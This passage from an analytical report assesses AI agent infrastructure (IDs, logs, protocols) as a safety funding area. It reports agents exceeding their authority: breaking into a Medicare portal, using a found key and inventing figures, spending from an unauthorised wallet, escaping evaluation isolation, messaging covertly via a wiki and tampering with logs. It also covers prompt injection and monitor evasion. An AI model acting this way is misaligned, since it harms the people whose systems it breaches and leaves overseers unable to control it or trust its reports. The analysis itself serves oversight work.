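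These models are now well out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The underlying problem is still relevant, because a model has to read a tool's description to use the tool.

The two studies call for different kinds of work. Developers can fix an ordinary vulnerability in a server once they know about it. Standards engineers can also deal with part of the poisoning problem. For example, the agent's software could store a hash of each tool's description when the user approves the tool, and ask for approval again if the description changes. That would catch a description that later becomes malicious, but not one that was malicious from the start.

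Fully preventing prompt injection would require the model to treat outside text as information and never as a command. Conventional programs store their instructions separately from the data they process, but a language model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the web page together as text. A protocol can label where each piece came from, but it cannot guarantee that the model will follow the labels. The alternative is to restrict what an agent may do after it has read something untrusted, for example by requiring the user to approve any payment. This can work well, but frequent requests lead users to approve them without checking.

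### Tracing a cause across two companies

Following a task from one company to another mostly requires an agreed log format. The first agent's software can attach a trace ID to its request, the second company can copy the ID into its log, and each record can refer to the one that led to it. Emirdag provides optional fields for this. These links show the order of events even if the companies' clocks differ by a second or two. The companies also need to hand over their logs when something goes wrong, which contracts or laws can require.

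An investigator can know the path a task took without knowing what caused the result. Suppose the second agent read 40 pages before it booked the suite. The investigator could remove each page in turn and rerun the task ten times without it, which takes 400 runs. If the agent books the suite in nine runs out of ten when it has every page, but never when the Lisbon listing is missing, the listing very probably caused the booking.

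But if two pages contained the same hidden instructions, removing either one alone would change nothing. Testing every pair of pages would take another 7,800 runs. The investigator also needs the exact pages, the same model and the same settings, some of which belong to another company or may no longer exist. When more agents are chained together, each one's output becomes another's input, and the number of possible explanations grows quickly. Nobody knows how much a log must contain for such a reconstruction to be reliable, so a standards committee can't just write a specification for it.

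### Checking a log without reading it

Engineers can already keep much of a log private. Birkholz and colleagues allow the issuer to encrypt a statement before registering it, so the log-keeper never has to see its contents. An investigator can then ask for one record and leave the others encrypted.

Redaction requires more care. In Emirdag's draft, a redacted field leaves behind a hash of the original value, which can be easy to reverse. If the value is a price in whole euros below €10,000, anyone can hash every possible price in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. The standard remedy is to add a long random number to the price before hashing, and to give that number only to people entitled to check the price. This also makes it easier to combine a permanent log with deletion, because once the company has destroyed the price and the random number, the hash left in the log no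 longer reveals the price.

A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a hidden price was below €500 without disclosing the price. This works because "below €500" has an exact definition. An auditor checking whether somebody hijacked the agent has no such definition. The company could let an AI system read the private log on secure hardware and report only a yes or a no. But the log would contain the attacker's text, which might fool the auditing system too, so checking a private log for hijacking takes more than cryptography.

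Chan and colleagues suggest a protocol for making agents forget confidential information from an interaction. A standards engineer could define the deletion request in an afternoon. It would be much harder to prove that the company receiving the request had removed the information from every memory, log and backup, since a company can always keep a copy that it doesn't disclose.

### Sorting the problems

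| Would a competent standards engineer know how to do this today? | Logs | Protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Tamper-evident storage; short proofs that an entry is present; safe redaction of single values | Message formats; tool lists; signed Agent Cards; tokens that work for only one service; alerts when a tool's description changes |
| Yes, once the parties agree | Which events and fields to record; shared trace IDs; access to logs after an incident; comparing roots | Common names for tasks; spending limits that the other side's software can enforce |
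| No | Proving that nothing went unrecorded when no other party saw it; finding a cause among many inputs and companies; establishing an agent's real reasons; checking a private log for hijacking | Making a model treat outside text only as information; verifying broad claims about what an agent can do; proving that another company has deleted shared information |

Several of the problems in the bottom row depend on how models behave, including how they respond to hidden instructions and whether their stated reasons are the real ones. A team of protocol engineers alone is unlikely to solve these problems, so a proposal that promises solutions should include people who study models.

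## Which AI risks this infrastructure could reduce

Agent infrastructure probably helps most against accidents and criminals who depend on reputable services, and least against a highly capable agent working inside the company that built it. Its importance therefore depends on the threat model, meaning an account of who or what causes harm, how, and with what abilities.

OpenAI's 2026 disclosures of misbehaving agents offer a rough test of whether a given tool would have worked, but they cannot show how much harm it would prevent overall. The company had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The sample is skewed because the cases come from one company and mostly from training and testing. OpenAI itself cautions that such cases do not show how often its models misbehave, according to ITPro's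 *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, warns in its database *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents.

### People who misuse agents

Suppose a fraudster's agent advertises holiday flats that don't exist. For an ID to deter this, the listing site has to require one, the ID has to lead to a real person, a victim has to complain, somebody has to trace the culprit, and other fraudsters have to expect the same treatment. If each step works 80% of the time, all five work about a third of the time. The link to a real person is probably the weakest step, because fraudsters already open bank accounts in other people's names. The site could instead ban the ID without finding anybody, which works if a new ID costs more than a scam brings in.

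Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses a hacking group called GTG-1002 that used Anthropic's Claude for espionage. The group divided the campaign among several agents so that each agent's share looked harmless. Agent IDs would not have helped the victims, because people who use agents to break into computers don't identify themselves. IDs might have helped Anthropic by letting a monitor link all the agents to one operator and assess their work as a whole. But the monitor would still have had to recognise the combined record as an attack, and a provider would have no such record if a group ran a downloadable model on its own machines.

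### Accidents during ordinary work

In an accident, neither the user nor the developer intends harm, but the agent exceeds its authority while doing its assigned task. OpenAI calls many of these cases misalignment, which is fair because nobody authorised what the agents did.

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent, after a government site refused it some of the data, broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The agent got in through the public reporting page without an account or password, so a check on account holders would not have stopped it. If the portal had required an ID from every automated visitor, it would have either turned the agent away or admitted it under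 OpenAI's name. In the second case, Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, would have known whom to call, but only if it had noticed the break-in. It had not, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Fixing the weakness in the portal, which is ordinary security work, would have been the surest way to prevent the break-in.

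Infrastructure could have done more about the delay afterwards. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament:

| Stage | Time taken | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's discovery of it | About 54 days | Monitoring of logs as the agent worked; detection by the portal |
| From discovery to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 29 days | A reporting deadline |
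| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | An agreed channel for urgent reports |

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the total delay only from 92 days to about 66, because most of it came before OpenAI discovered the incident. Logs reduce harm only if a person or program reads them soon enough. OpenAI had records of what the agent did, but found the incident only in a later review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

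Better credentials would have made a clearer difference in another case. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) describes an agent that found a programming key online while looking up earnings figures and used it without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up. Tying the key to a particular machine would have made it useless to the agent, but no credential would have stopped the agent from inventing numbers.

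A harder case came in June, when a model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Forlini reports that the model considered in its written reasoning whether it had permission, then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned". A spending limit on the testers' own wallet would not have stopped the payment. The recipient could have compared the agent's ID with the wallet's owner and refused the payment, but sellers have little reason to turn away money.

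### Failures among many agents

Agents that are each safe enough alone can still cause harm together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. Agents can fail to cooperate despite having the same goal (miscoordination) or when their goals differ (conflict). The third kind, collusion, is undesirable cooperation, for example between competing sellers. Training each agent to obey its user does not prevent conflict if the users want different things. Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make these failures more likely, such as private information, feedback loops and the difficulty of making credible promises.

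Interaction protocols help most directly with miscoordination. Two AI travel agents working for one family could each book a hotel because neither can see the other's bookings, and a shared booking status would prevent this. The most likely obstacle is that one company's software doesn't support the status field.

Preventing conflict between agents requires rules that someone can enforce. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave several Claude agents incompatible goals for the same code, such as converting it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut each other down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware. An administrator could have removed much of the opportunity for conflict by giving each agent its own files to edit. On the open internet there is often no administrator, so agents for different companies would need escrow or some other commitment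 device that both sides accept. The side that expects to win has little reason to accept one.

Logs are least useful against collusion. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) cites economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating, so even a perfect log of their messages would contain no agreement. IDs could at least show whether apparently competing agents had the same owner, and a shared record of transactions might reveal a suspicious pattern.

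Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind also argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents. For example, one agent searches for company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third runs the calculations, producing a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone. If enough abilities combined in this way, no developer would have built the whole system, so none could test it before release.

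They propose putting the agents in a controlled market. Every agent, including any that another agent creates, would need an ID tied to a verified legal owner. A tamper-evident ledger would record transactions, and agents taking on risky tasks would post a bond that they lose if they cause harm. If activity surged, automatic circuit breakers would raise the cost of transactions or pause trading while people investigated, and overseers could revoke an offender's ID.

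This gives infrastructure a much larger role than in a fraud case, but also requires much more of it. Recognising a dangerous surge is the most doubtful step, because Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to adapt to any fixed threshold. They recommend keeping thresholds secret and changing them. They also see a conflict between safety and usefulness, because a market that cannot affect the outside world is of little use, but every connection to that world is a possible leak. Whoever controls the central registry could also abuse it.

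They argue that standard protocols such as MCP and A2A would help a patchwork AGI to form. If common standards make connecting agents almost effortless, the network could grow faster than its safeguards. A messaging protocol with no controls could therefore increase the risk that a reviewer hopes to reduce. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* cites both this paper and Hammond and colleagues as inspirations for the 2026 joint call.

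### The compliance objection

The remaining threat is a capable agent that deliberately pursues its own goals. The closest thing to a test is the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), research models got around the controls isolating them during a cybersecurity evaluation, communicated without permission, and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research network. Greenblatt (2026) reported from an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research that about 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorised messaging and some tried to tamper with logs. The agents were only trying to pass the evaluation. An agent that sought lasting power and took care to hide that aim would be harder to deal with.

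Critics of agent infrastructure have a strong argument that an ID scheme binds only the agents whose operators accept it, and that these are mostly agents that would have caused little trouble anyway. A capable agent that wanted to avoid the scheme could use someone else's credentials, and every check would then correctly identify the owner of the credentials but miss the agent using them. The agent would also have a motive to corrupt any record that incriminated it. The agents in July used other people's exposed credentials, and some targeted the logs, even though they had no long-term plan.

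The agent might not need to deal with outsiders. AI companies use their strongest models internally before they release them, and a model that helps with research could sabotage a safety test or influence the training of its successor. No hotel, bank or website would be able to ask for its ID. In July the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI, where no outside protocol applied. IDs could also increase the risk if companies relaxed their other checks for agents that had one.

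On this view, the money should go to the source of the problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, argued that developers have to fix the training process but do not know how. In September, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio wrote that automated graders had probably rewarded successful cheating in earlier training, as Forlini reports. OpenAI's figures also suggest a cause inside the company. Of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Giving agents an acceptable way to give up on an impossible task might have prevented more than any ID scheme.

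### How far the replies succeed

Platforms don't have to rely on an agent's good will, because they can turn away any agent without a valid ID, as Chan proposed. This works well where a service expects only agents, but less well where people use it too, because an agent can then sign up as a person. Anderson describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, and instances of the model used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. A label saying "AI agent under test" would have been very useful to that maintainer. To guarantee such a label, GitHub would have to establish that every unlabelled account belonged to a person, which would take away some of its users' privacy.

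Another reply is that most of the harm may come before agents become capable enough to defeat such checks. The 2026 cases partly support this, because the agents made little consistent effort to hide and left long records of their actions. But the harm in the published cases has been modest, and the July agents could already find and exploit unknown security flaws. The period in which IDs work against the most capable agents may be short, or partly over. The argument is stronger for ordinary agents, because millions of people will keep using cheaper, weaker models after the best ones can evade an ID check. Those models will still cause accidents, and fraudsters will still use them.

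The best reply is that records help people notice trouble early, and they did give warning of the July attack. An internal team at OpenAI saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know what the first team had seen. OpenAI had also switched off some monitoring for these evaluations, as Anderson notes. A better log format would have changed little, but a rule about who must be told of such an alert and who must then stop the run might have made a large difference.

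Developers may also keep what they learn to themselves, which is a reason to keep records outside the company. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Outside researchers connected the activity to OpenAI partly through internet addresses, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI had classified the behaviour as a research matter rather than a security one, and the company acknowledged some incidents only after others had made them public, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. Because the researchers made the connection without agent IDs, the wiki case is only limited evidence for the value of IDs. An ID would have saved them time and shown the site's administrator where to complain.

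The point about agents inside one company counts heavily against ID standards and protocols, but less against logs and oversight layers, which a company can install on its own network. After the attack, OpenAI promised stronger isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more computing power for monitoring its models' reasoning. A reviewer should credit the benefits of such measures to internal monitoring rather than to a standard for identifying agents on the web, even if a proposal calls both "agent infrastructure".

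### Why people who agree on the facts rank the work differently

Anderson, Mowshowitz and OpenAI discuss the same attack but have different priorities. Anderson focuses on groups of agents, arguing that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to many, and that when one copy of a model starts to misbehave in some situation, other copies are likely to follow. He adds, more speculatively, that groups of rogue agents will tend towards more ambitious goals, but concedes that the July evidence for this is mixed. Mowshowitz focuses on training, while OpenAI wants investment in alignment, control and security together.

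A simple calculation shows how much the weights matter. Suppose two reviewers agree on how much harm of each kind a programme of agent infrastructure would prevent, and how much the same money would prevent if spent on better training. All the numbers here are invented:

| Threat model | Prevented by infrastructure | Prevented by better training | Share of total harm, reviewer A | Share of total harm, reviewer B |
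|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 10% | 2% | 30% | 4% |
| Accidents | 20% | 10% | 30% | 1% |
| Failures among many agents | 15% | 3% | 30% | 5% |
| An agent with its own goals | 1% | 5% | 10% | 90% |

Reviewer A estimates that infrastructure would prevent about 14% of all expected harm and better training 5%. Reviewer B also estimates 5% for training, but only about 2% for infrastructure. They already agree about the Medicare breach, so discussing it further would not bring their estimates closer together.

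Discussing the 1% in the bottom row would be more useful for the reviewers. If infrastructure could prevent just under 4% of the harm from agents with their own goals, reviewer B would rank the two programmes equally. That depends mainly on whether records lead people to stop a dangerous system in time, and on whether companies apply the same tools to their internal agents. If reviewer B also thinks the total harm at stake is a thousand times larger than reviewer A does, B expects infrastructure to do far more good than A expects, but still ranks it second.

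## How neglected the work is

Agent infrastructure as a whole is no longer neglected. In late 2026 hundreds of people in standards bodies, government agencies and companies were working on agent identity and protocols, and most had commercial reasons to continue. Far less work appears to go into monitoring that combines data from several companies, or into emergency stops that would halt agents across a market, because no single company gains much by paying for either. A reviewer therefore has to count the effort spent on the specific problem a project addresses, which the usual counts measure poorly.

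### Who was working on it in late 2026

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three lines of work: supporting industry-led standards, helping developers make their protocols work together, and researching agent authentication and security. It gives no budget or staff numbers. In October, *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) listed two products from the initiative so far, a concept paper on agent identity and a request for comments on agent security.

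Four NIST employees wrote the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update, and NIST used them to write its ten tenets for agent identity. The work is useful, but it is mostly engineering guidance. The project will end with a practice guide that includes example systems NIST builds from commercially available technology.

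Interest in agents grew quickly at the IETF. A side meeting on agent communication in Montreal drew 125 people in the room and about as many online (IETF, *Agentic AI communications*, 2026). By March 2026, there were so many separate efforts that the IETF scheduled a session just to coordinate them (Internet Society, *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*). The July meeting in Vienna set an attendance record, with 1,230 people on site and 672 online (APNIC, *AI, IPv6, and the future Internet at IETF 126*, 2026). Three of its five sessions on possible new work concerned agents (Wood, *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna*, 2026).

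One of the three has since become a working group called DAWN, whose charter the IETF approved in October. It will specify how software finds an agent and learns how to contact it. Another session, agentproto, covered communication between agents. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) records a show of hands in which people favoured forming a working group by 154 to 51 but rejected the proposed scope by 124 to 38. The minutes also list 137 people willing to write or review drafts and 42 willing to implement the protocols.

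The IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* listed 12 related drafts in July, including one that a later draft had replaced. Judging by their names, six of the other 11 are about carrying agent traffic over Media over QUIC (a streaming technology), three describe frameworks or use cases, and two concern identity or security. None appears to be about monitoring agents across companies or stopping them in an emergency.

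Nobody seems to have published a count of agent drafts across the whole IETF, and a count would be hard to interpret because anybody can submit a draft. The first two drafts alphabetically in the IETF index of 18 November are both about AI and appear to have the same author.

The Linux Foundation now hosts both of the main protocols, A2A and MCP. A2A reached version 1.0 in April and has the support of over 150 organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Salesforce, according to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026). Anthropic contributed MCP when the Linux Foundation set up its Agentic AI Foundation (Nicoud, 2025). The OpenID Foundation has a community group on AI and identity, with a subgroup that catalogues security threats, and the W3C has a group on web agents. Flanagan also lists ISO, IEEE, OASIS and the ITU-T, but finds less direct duplication between the W3C's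 work and the IETF's than one might expect.

Vendors are also writing drafts. Identity Digital (2026) submitted one in June that would use the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses, to tie each agent to an accountable owner. GoDaddy and Infoblox are promoting two others that also rely on DNS, according to Techzine's *Infoblox and GoDaddy to identify AI agents via DNS*. All three companies sell domain names or related services, so they would benefit from a standard built on DNS.

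### From headcounts to effort

Almost no public figures exist for money or staff time, so any total is a guess. Guessing is still worthwhile because the existing counts can be badly misleading.

Suppose each of the 600 responses to NIST took 20 hours to write. That makes 12,000 hours, or about seven years of work for one person. If the 137 volunteers in Vienna each spend 5% of their time on drafts, together they do the work of about seven full-time people. Suppose also that each of the 150 organisations behind A2A has two engineers working on agent protocols, with each engineer costing $250,000 a year. That would be 300 people and $75 million a year.

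All of these assumptions are invented, and some of the 150 organisations may have contributed little more than their name. But far more of the work probably happens in product teams than in standards meetings, and the product teams' work is the hardest to count. A reviewer who looks only at committees and grants will overestimate how neglected the field is.

### What Chan expected companies to build

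Much of the effort is commercial, so it helps to know which problems companies have reason to solve. Chan sorts infrastructure by whether companies have reason to provide it in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Google's protocol was already an example of private work at the time.

Chan expects developers to have strong incentives to build infrastructure that makes an agent more attractive to its user. People are more likely to use an agent they can control, so developers have reason to offer limited permissions, previews of the agent's actions, and ways to undo them. Even with this incentive, a company might set the default spending limit too high or hide the undo button, and Chan notes that it took regulation to make fraudulent card charges easier to dispute.

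He is also optimistic about dealings between agents and platforms. A shop wants to block spam bots but admit agents that come to buy something, and the developers of those agents want them admitted, so both sides gain from a way to tell the two apart. Developers also benefit from common protocols between agents, reputation systems, and ways for agents to make credible commitments.

AI companies have weak incentives to address systemic risks, because few customers choose an agent for its effect on everyone else. In Chan's example, several businesses use the same company's agent to manage their inventory, and an attacker hijacks all of them with one prompt injection on a supplier's website. If AI companies pooled anonymised records of their agents' activity, somebody might spot the pattern. A "circuit breaker" protocol could then restrict the agents until the danger passed. But competitors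 are reluctant to share information, and each would benefit from a safeguard the others paid for.

Finance is a discouraging precedent. The United States created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which watches for risks across the financial system, only after the 2008 crisis. The Securities and Exchange Commission standardised stock market circuit breakers after the 1987 crash.

Chan thinks governments are clearly needed for only one of the missing parts, a way for private systems to check official IDs. For the others, he recommends that agencies watch for problems and perhaps bring companies together. He also cautions that large platforms may be too slow to act on their own incentives.

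Chan's workshop talk urged alignment researchers to work on agent infrastructure. That advice is compatible with this analysis if researchers choose the parts that companies are likely to neglect or build badly. The talk is weaker support for writing another sign-in protocol.

### How the forecasts have held up

Chan was largely right about user control, at least for businesses. In August, NIST reported that many vendors were building systems to register agents, issue their credentials and manage their permissions. Consumers are less well served, since a shop may still be unable to tell a customer's agent from the customer. Building these products also hasn't been enough to get them widely used, and many companies still run agents on shared keys.

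His forecast for protocols has held up too. Companies built MCP and A2A, and people then took the remaining problems to the standards bodies Chan had named as suitable. There is less sign of reputation systems and credible commitments. Both are still in the 2026 joint call, which suggests that its funders do not expect the market to provide good versions soon.

Chan saw no evidence of a compatibility problem when he wrote, but by July Wood was describing a rush of competing, overlapping protocols for agents. One participant in Vienna replied to such worries that "fragmentation" could also describe early experimentation. It is too soon to say who is right.

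Developments on systemic risks so far fit Chan's forecast, though the evidence is thin. Of the IETF's three sessions on agents, the one closest to systemic risks was about gateways that pass requests between agents. Its topics included policy control and observability, but its organisers were not yet seeking a working group. Chan mentions that the Frontier Model Forum arranged an information-sharing agreement between AI companies, which is a start. But OpenAI's own teams failed to pass on what they knew before the Hugging Face attack, so routine sharing between rivals seems unlikely to arise by itself.

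A list of drafts and meetings can't establish how neglected the work is. AI companies could be exchanging alerts under confidentiality agreements, and a stock exchange can already stop agents from trading with the same halt it uses for everybody else. The lack of visible work on pooled monitoring is a reason to suspect that it is neglected, but a funder should ask the AI companies and exchanges before assuming so.

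### A hundredfold difference from one choice

Suppose a funder is considering a $1 million grant for work on revoking agents' authority across companies. One reviewer estimates current spending on the problem at $10 million. Another estimates it at $1 billion because they include all spending on digital identity. These figures are illustrative.

The grant raises the smaller pool by 10% and the larger by 0.1%. With logarithmic returns, the share of the problem that the grant solves is T × ln(1 + grant/pool), where T is the constant from the marginal-value formula. If doubling the resources solves 10% of the problem, then:

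- with a $10 million pool, the grant solves about 1.4% of the problem;
- with a $1 billion pool, it solves about 0.014%.

The reviewers agree about the project itself, but their estimates differ about a hundredfold. 80,000 Hours considers a gap that large enough to be reasonably confident in a ranking, so the choice of pool alone can produce a ranking that looks reliable.

The pool should include only resources aimed at the same sub-problem. For revocation across companies, that means people working on exactly that, plus any general identity work that would help solve it, but not teams that build login pages for office workers. If 1% of the $1 billion would help, the pool is $10 million.

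An estimate that counts a smaller pool of money should also count a smaller share of the harm. Suppose the $1 billion is spread evenly over 100 sub-problems, each responsible for 1% of the harm. Choosing one divides both R and V by 100, so V × T / R stays the same. If a sub-problem is as tractable as the average, it is a better use of money only if its share of the money is smaller than its share of the harm. If emergency stops could prevent 5% of the harm and received 0.1% of the money, an extra dollar there would do 50 times as much good as the average dollar.

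The pool should also include money that will arrive later without the grant. If companies are going to spend another $90 million on revocation over the next three years because their customers want it, the relevant total is $100 million, and a $1 million grant adds 1% rather than 10%. At $30 million a year, companies would spend another $1 million in about 12 days, so the grant brings the result forward by roughly that long.

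Twelve days could matter if the harm were imminent. Early money can also change the outcome, for example if the project exposes a flaw before a protocol becomes entrenched. In that case an applicant should name the decision the project would change and say when it will be made. The joint call's "philanthropic fit" test serves a similar purpose, since it concerns what companies will do unaided.

### Crowded in some places

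Although the list above suggests a crowded field, people who think its safety-relevant part is neglected can point to what the same groups leave out. The charter of the IETF's DAWN working group, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), excludes identity management for agents and methods of evaluating trust. NIST's identity project did not originally aim to cover external agents from untrusted sources. In Vienna, one participant objected that the draft charter for agentproto ruled out "AI agent behavioral security" altogether.

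A working group can sensibly leave out work that another group is doing. DAWN will coordinate with OAuth and WIMSE, two existing IETF groups that work on credentials, and one of agentproto's proponents said he expected the OAuth group to handle rules on what an agent may do. A reviewer who reads only DAWN's charter would wrongly conclude that the IETF is ignoring agent identity.

It is more worrying when each group assumes another will deal with a problem. Naveed Ihsanullah, who wrote Identity Digital's draft, raised a possible case in Vienna when he asked which group would keep a lasting record of who owned an agent, since the credentials from OAuth and WIMSE expire. His company hopes to supply the answer, but the question is fair, because an investigator who reads a log six months after an incident needs to know who was responsible for the agent at the time.

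Two other comments in the IETF minutes concern problems this reference classes as at least partly open. Pamela Dingle said that revoking a session is much harder than starting one, especially if the agent is no longer available. Stephen Farrell warned that nobody had shown how to pass complicated authorisation information between agents safely, and suggested waiting for a proof of concept. Experts have noticed these problems, but a proof of concept needs people to build it, and far more people offered to write documents than to build anything.

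The crowded part of the field also matters for safety. Ordinary credentials tied to one machine would have stopped the OpenAI agent that used a key it found online. Vendors sell such credentials because their customers want to avoid accidents and theft. Safety-relevant work is neglected only for some kinds of safety, mainly those that benefit people who aren't the vendor's customers.

### Objections to neglectedness as a criterion

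The formula favours small fields, which can be a mistake when returns increase with size. A communication protocol becomes more useful to each member as others adopt it. If its value depends on how many pairs of organisations can connect, recruiting a 151st organisation to A2A adds 150 possible pairs, while recruiting an eleventh to a rival protocol adds 10. By that measure, the A2A recruit adds 15 times as much value, even though A2A is much less neglected.

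This is another reason not to use the logarithmic rule for adoption. It doesn't show that philanthropists should pay to promote A2A, because Google and Microsoft would probably recruit the 151st member anyway. When returns are increasing, the estimate must still account for what others will do, but by forecasting it rather than dividing by R.

A field may also be crowded because many capable people have concluded that it is important and that they can make progress. If so, a large R is a reason to raise the estimates of V and T. How far to raise them depends on why people entered the field. Many vendors have taken up agent sign-in because they expect to sell it, which is decent evidence that the problem is solvable and that customers care about it, but very little evidence about catastrophic risk.

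The same reasoning gives a reviewer grounds for suspicion when nobody is working on a problem. Perhaps nobody pools monitoring data because nobody knows what to look for in it, or because lawyers worry about competitors sharing information. A reviewer should ask for the reason before counting neglect in a project's favor. In finance, the lack of a standard did not mean that one was impossible, since exchanges could have adopted common rules for halting trading before the 1987 crash. But regulators imposed those rules, and a research grant does not give its recipients that authority.

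Crowded fields also have shortages. Agentproto attracted more than three times as many people willing to write or review drafts as to implement them. A single figure for the whole field would hide this shortage of implementers, even though paying two engineers to build and attack a working version could do more good than paying for a 138th reviewer.

Some critics would drop neglectedness and have funders estimate what the next dollar would buy. They are right whenever a funder can make that estimate, which is often possible for a specific proposal by asking who else would do the work and how soon. Neglectedness is more useful earlier, when a funder is deciding which sub-problems to examine more closely.

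### Verdicts by sub-problem

These ratings describe how much effort each problem is likely to receive without philanthropic help. They don't measure how much harm the problem causes or how hard it is to solve.

| Sub-problem | Neglected? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials and permissions for agents inside one company | No | Vendors sell them, and NIST is writing guidance on existing standards |
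| Messaging between agents and tools, and finding agents | No | Over 150 organisations back A2A, and DAWN has a charter |
| Helping websites recognise agents that identify themselves | No | Both sides gain, and the IETF has a group on it |
| Distinguishing consumers' agents from the consumers | Somewhat | Businesses want it, but the work is at an early stage |
| Log formats and tamper-evident storage | Slightly | ISO and CEN are writing standards, and several IETF drafts overlap |
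| Reconstructing causes from several companies' logs | Probably | Standards cover the format of the record more than whether it can explain an incident |
| Lasting records of who owns an agent | Somewhat | Vendors have drafts, but existing groups may each leave it to another |
| Delegation and revocation across companies | Somewhat | Experts know about the gap, but few have offered to build and test solutions |
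| Reputation systems and credible commitments between agents | Somewhat | Companies have reason to build them, though funders still see gaps |
| Monitoring pooled across companies | Probably very | Each company bears the cost and competitors share the benefit |
| Emergency stops across companies | Probably very, outside financial markets | They need common rules and somebody with the authority to use them |

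## How tractable the work is

Experts who have rated this kind of work expect funding to produce technical progress fairly quickly. Wide use of any particular design is much less likely. The history of internet security suggests that adoption depends largely on who pays for a design and who benefits from it.

### What 53 experts thought $10 million would buy

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 people, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated only areas they knew, on a five-point scale, by how strongly they agreed with two statements:

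- Importance: solving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million of extra funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each question. The list had no item for agent infrastructure as such. The nearest areas were:

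| Area | What it covered | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of LLM agents | Automated tools that track what agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 4th |
| Multi-agent security | Risks among many agents, and defences such as secure communication protocols | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 8th |
| Transparency, information asymmetries and communication protocols | How agents' knowledge of each other affects cooperation, and secure ways to exchange information | 4.00 (5) | 4.25 (4) | 16th |
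| Access control and interface hardening | Restricting access to a model's weights | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 44th |
| Peer incentivisation and automated mechanism design | Ways to reward cooperation, including contracts between agents | 3.00 (4) | 3.75 (4) | 56th |

The access control item was about protecting model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, from theft. Its low tractability score doesn't mean that spending limits or agent credentials are hard to build, or that controlling agents' access is less tractable than monitoring them. The item on incentives is a closer match for escrow and other commitment devices, and respondents doubted its importance more than its tractability.

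The samples are tiny. Only four people rated the tractability of communication protocols, and if one of them had answered two points lower, the average would have fallen from 4.25 to 3.75 and the area from 16th to about 27th. The survey is also a poor guide to logging what agents do. The two ranked areas that mentioned logs were about detecting intruders in AI infrastructure (33rd) and building monitoring into hardware (49th). O'Brien and colleagues dropped all four areas under "accountability", including audit systems that log what models do, because too few people rated them.

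Respondents may also have rated the areas too generously. They chose which areas to rate, probably often their own, and 52 of the 53 considered at least one both important and tractable. Of those who gave their background, 84% worked in machine learning or computer science and only 7% in policy or governance, so few are likely to have taken a specification through a standards body.

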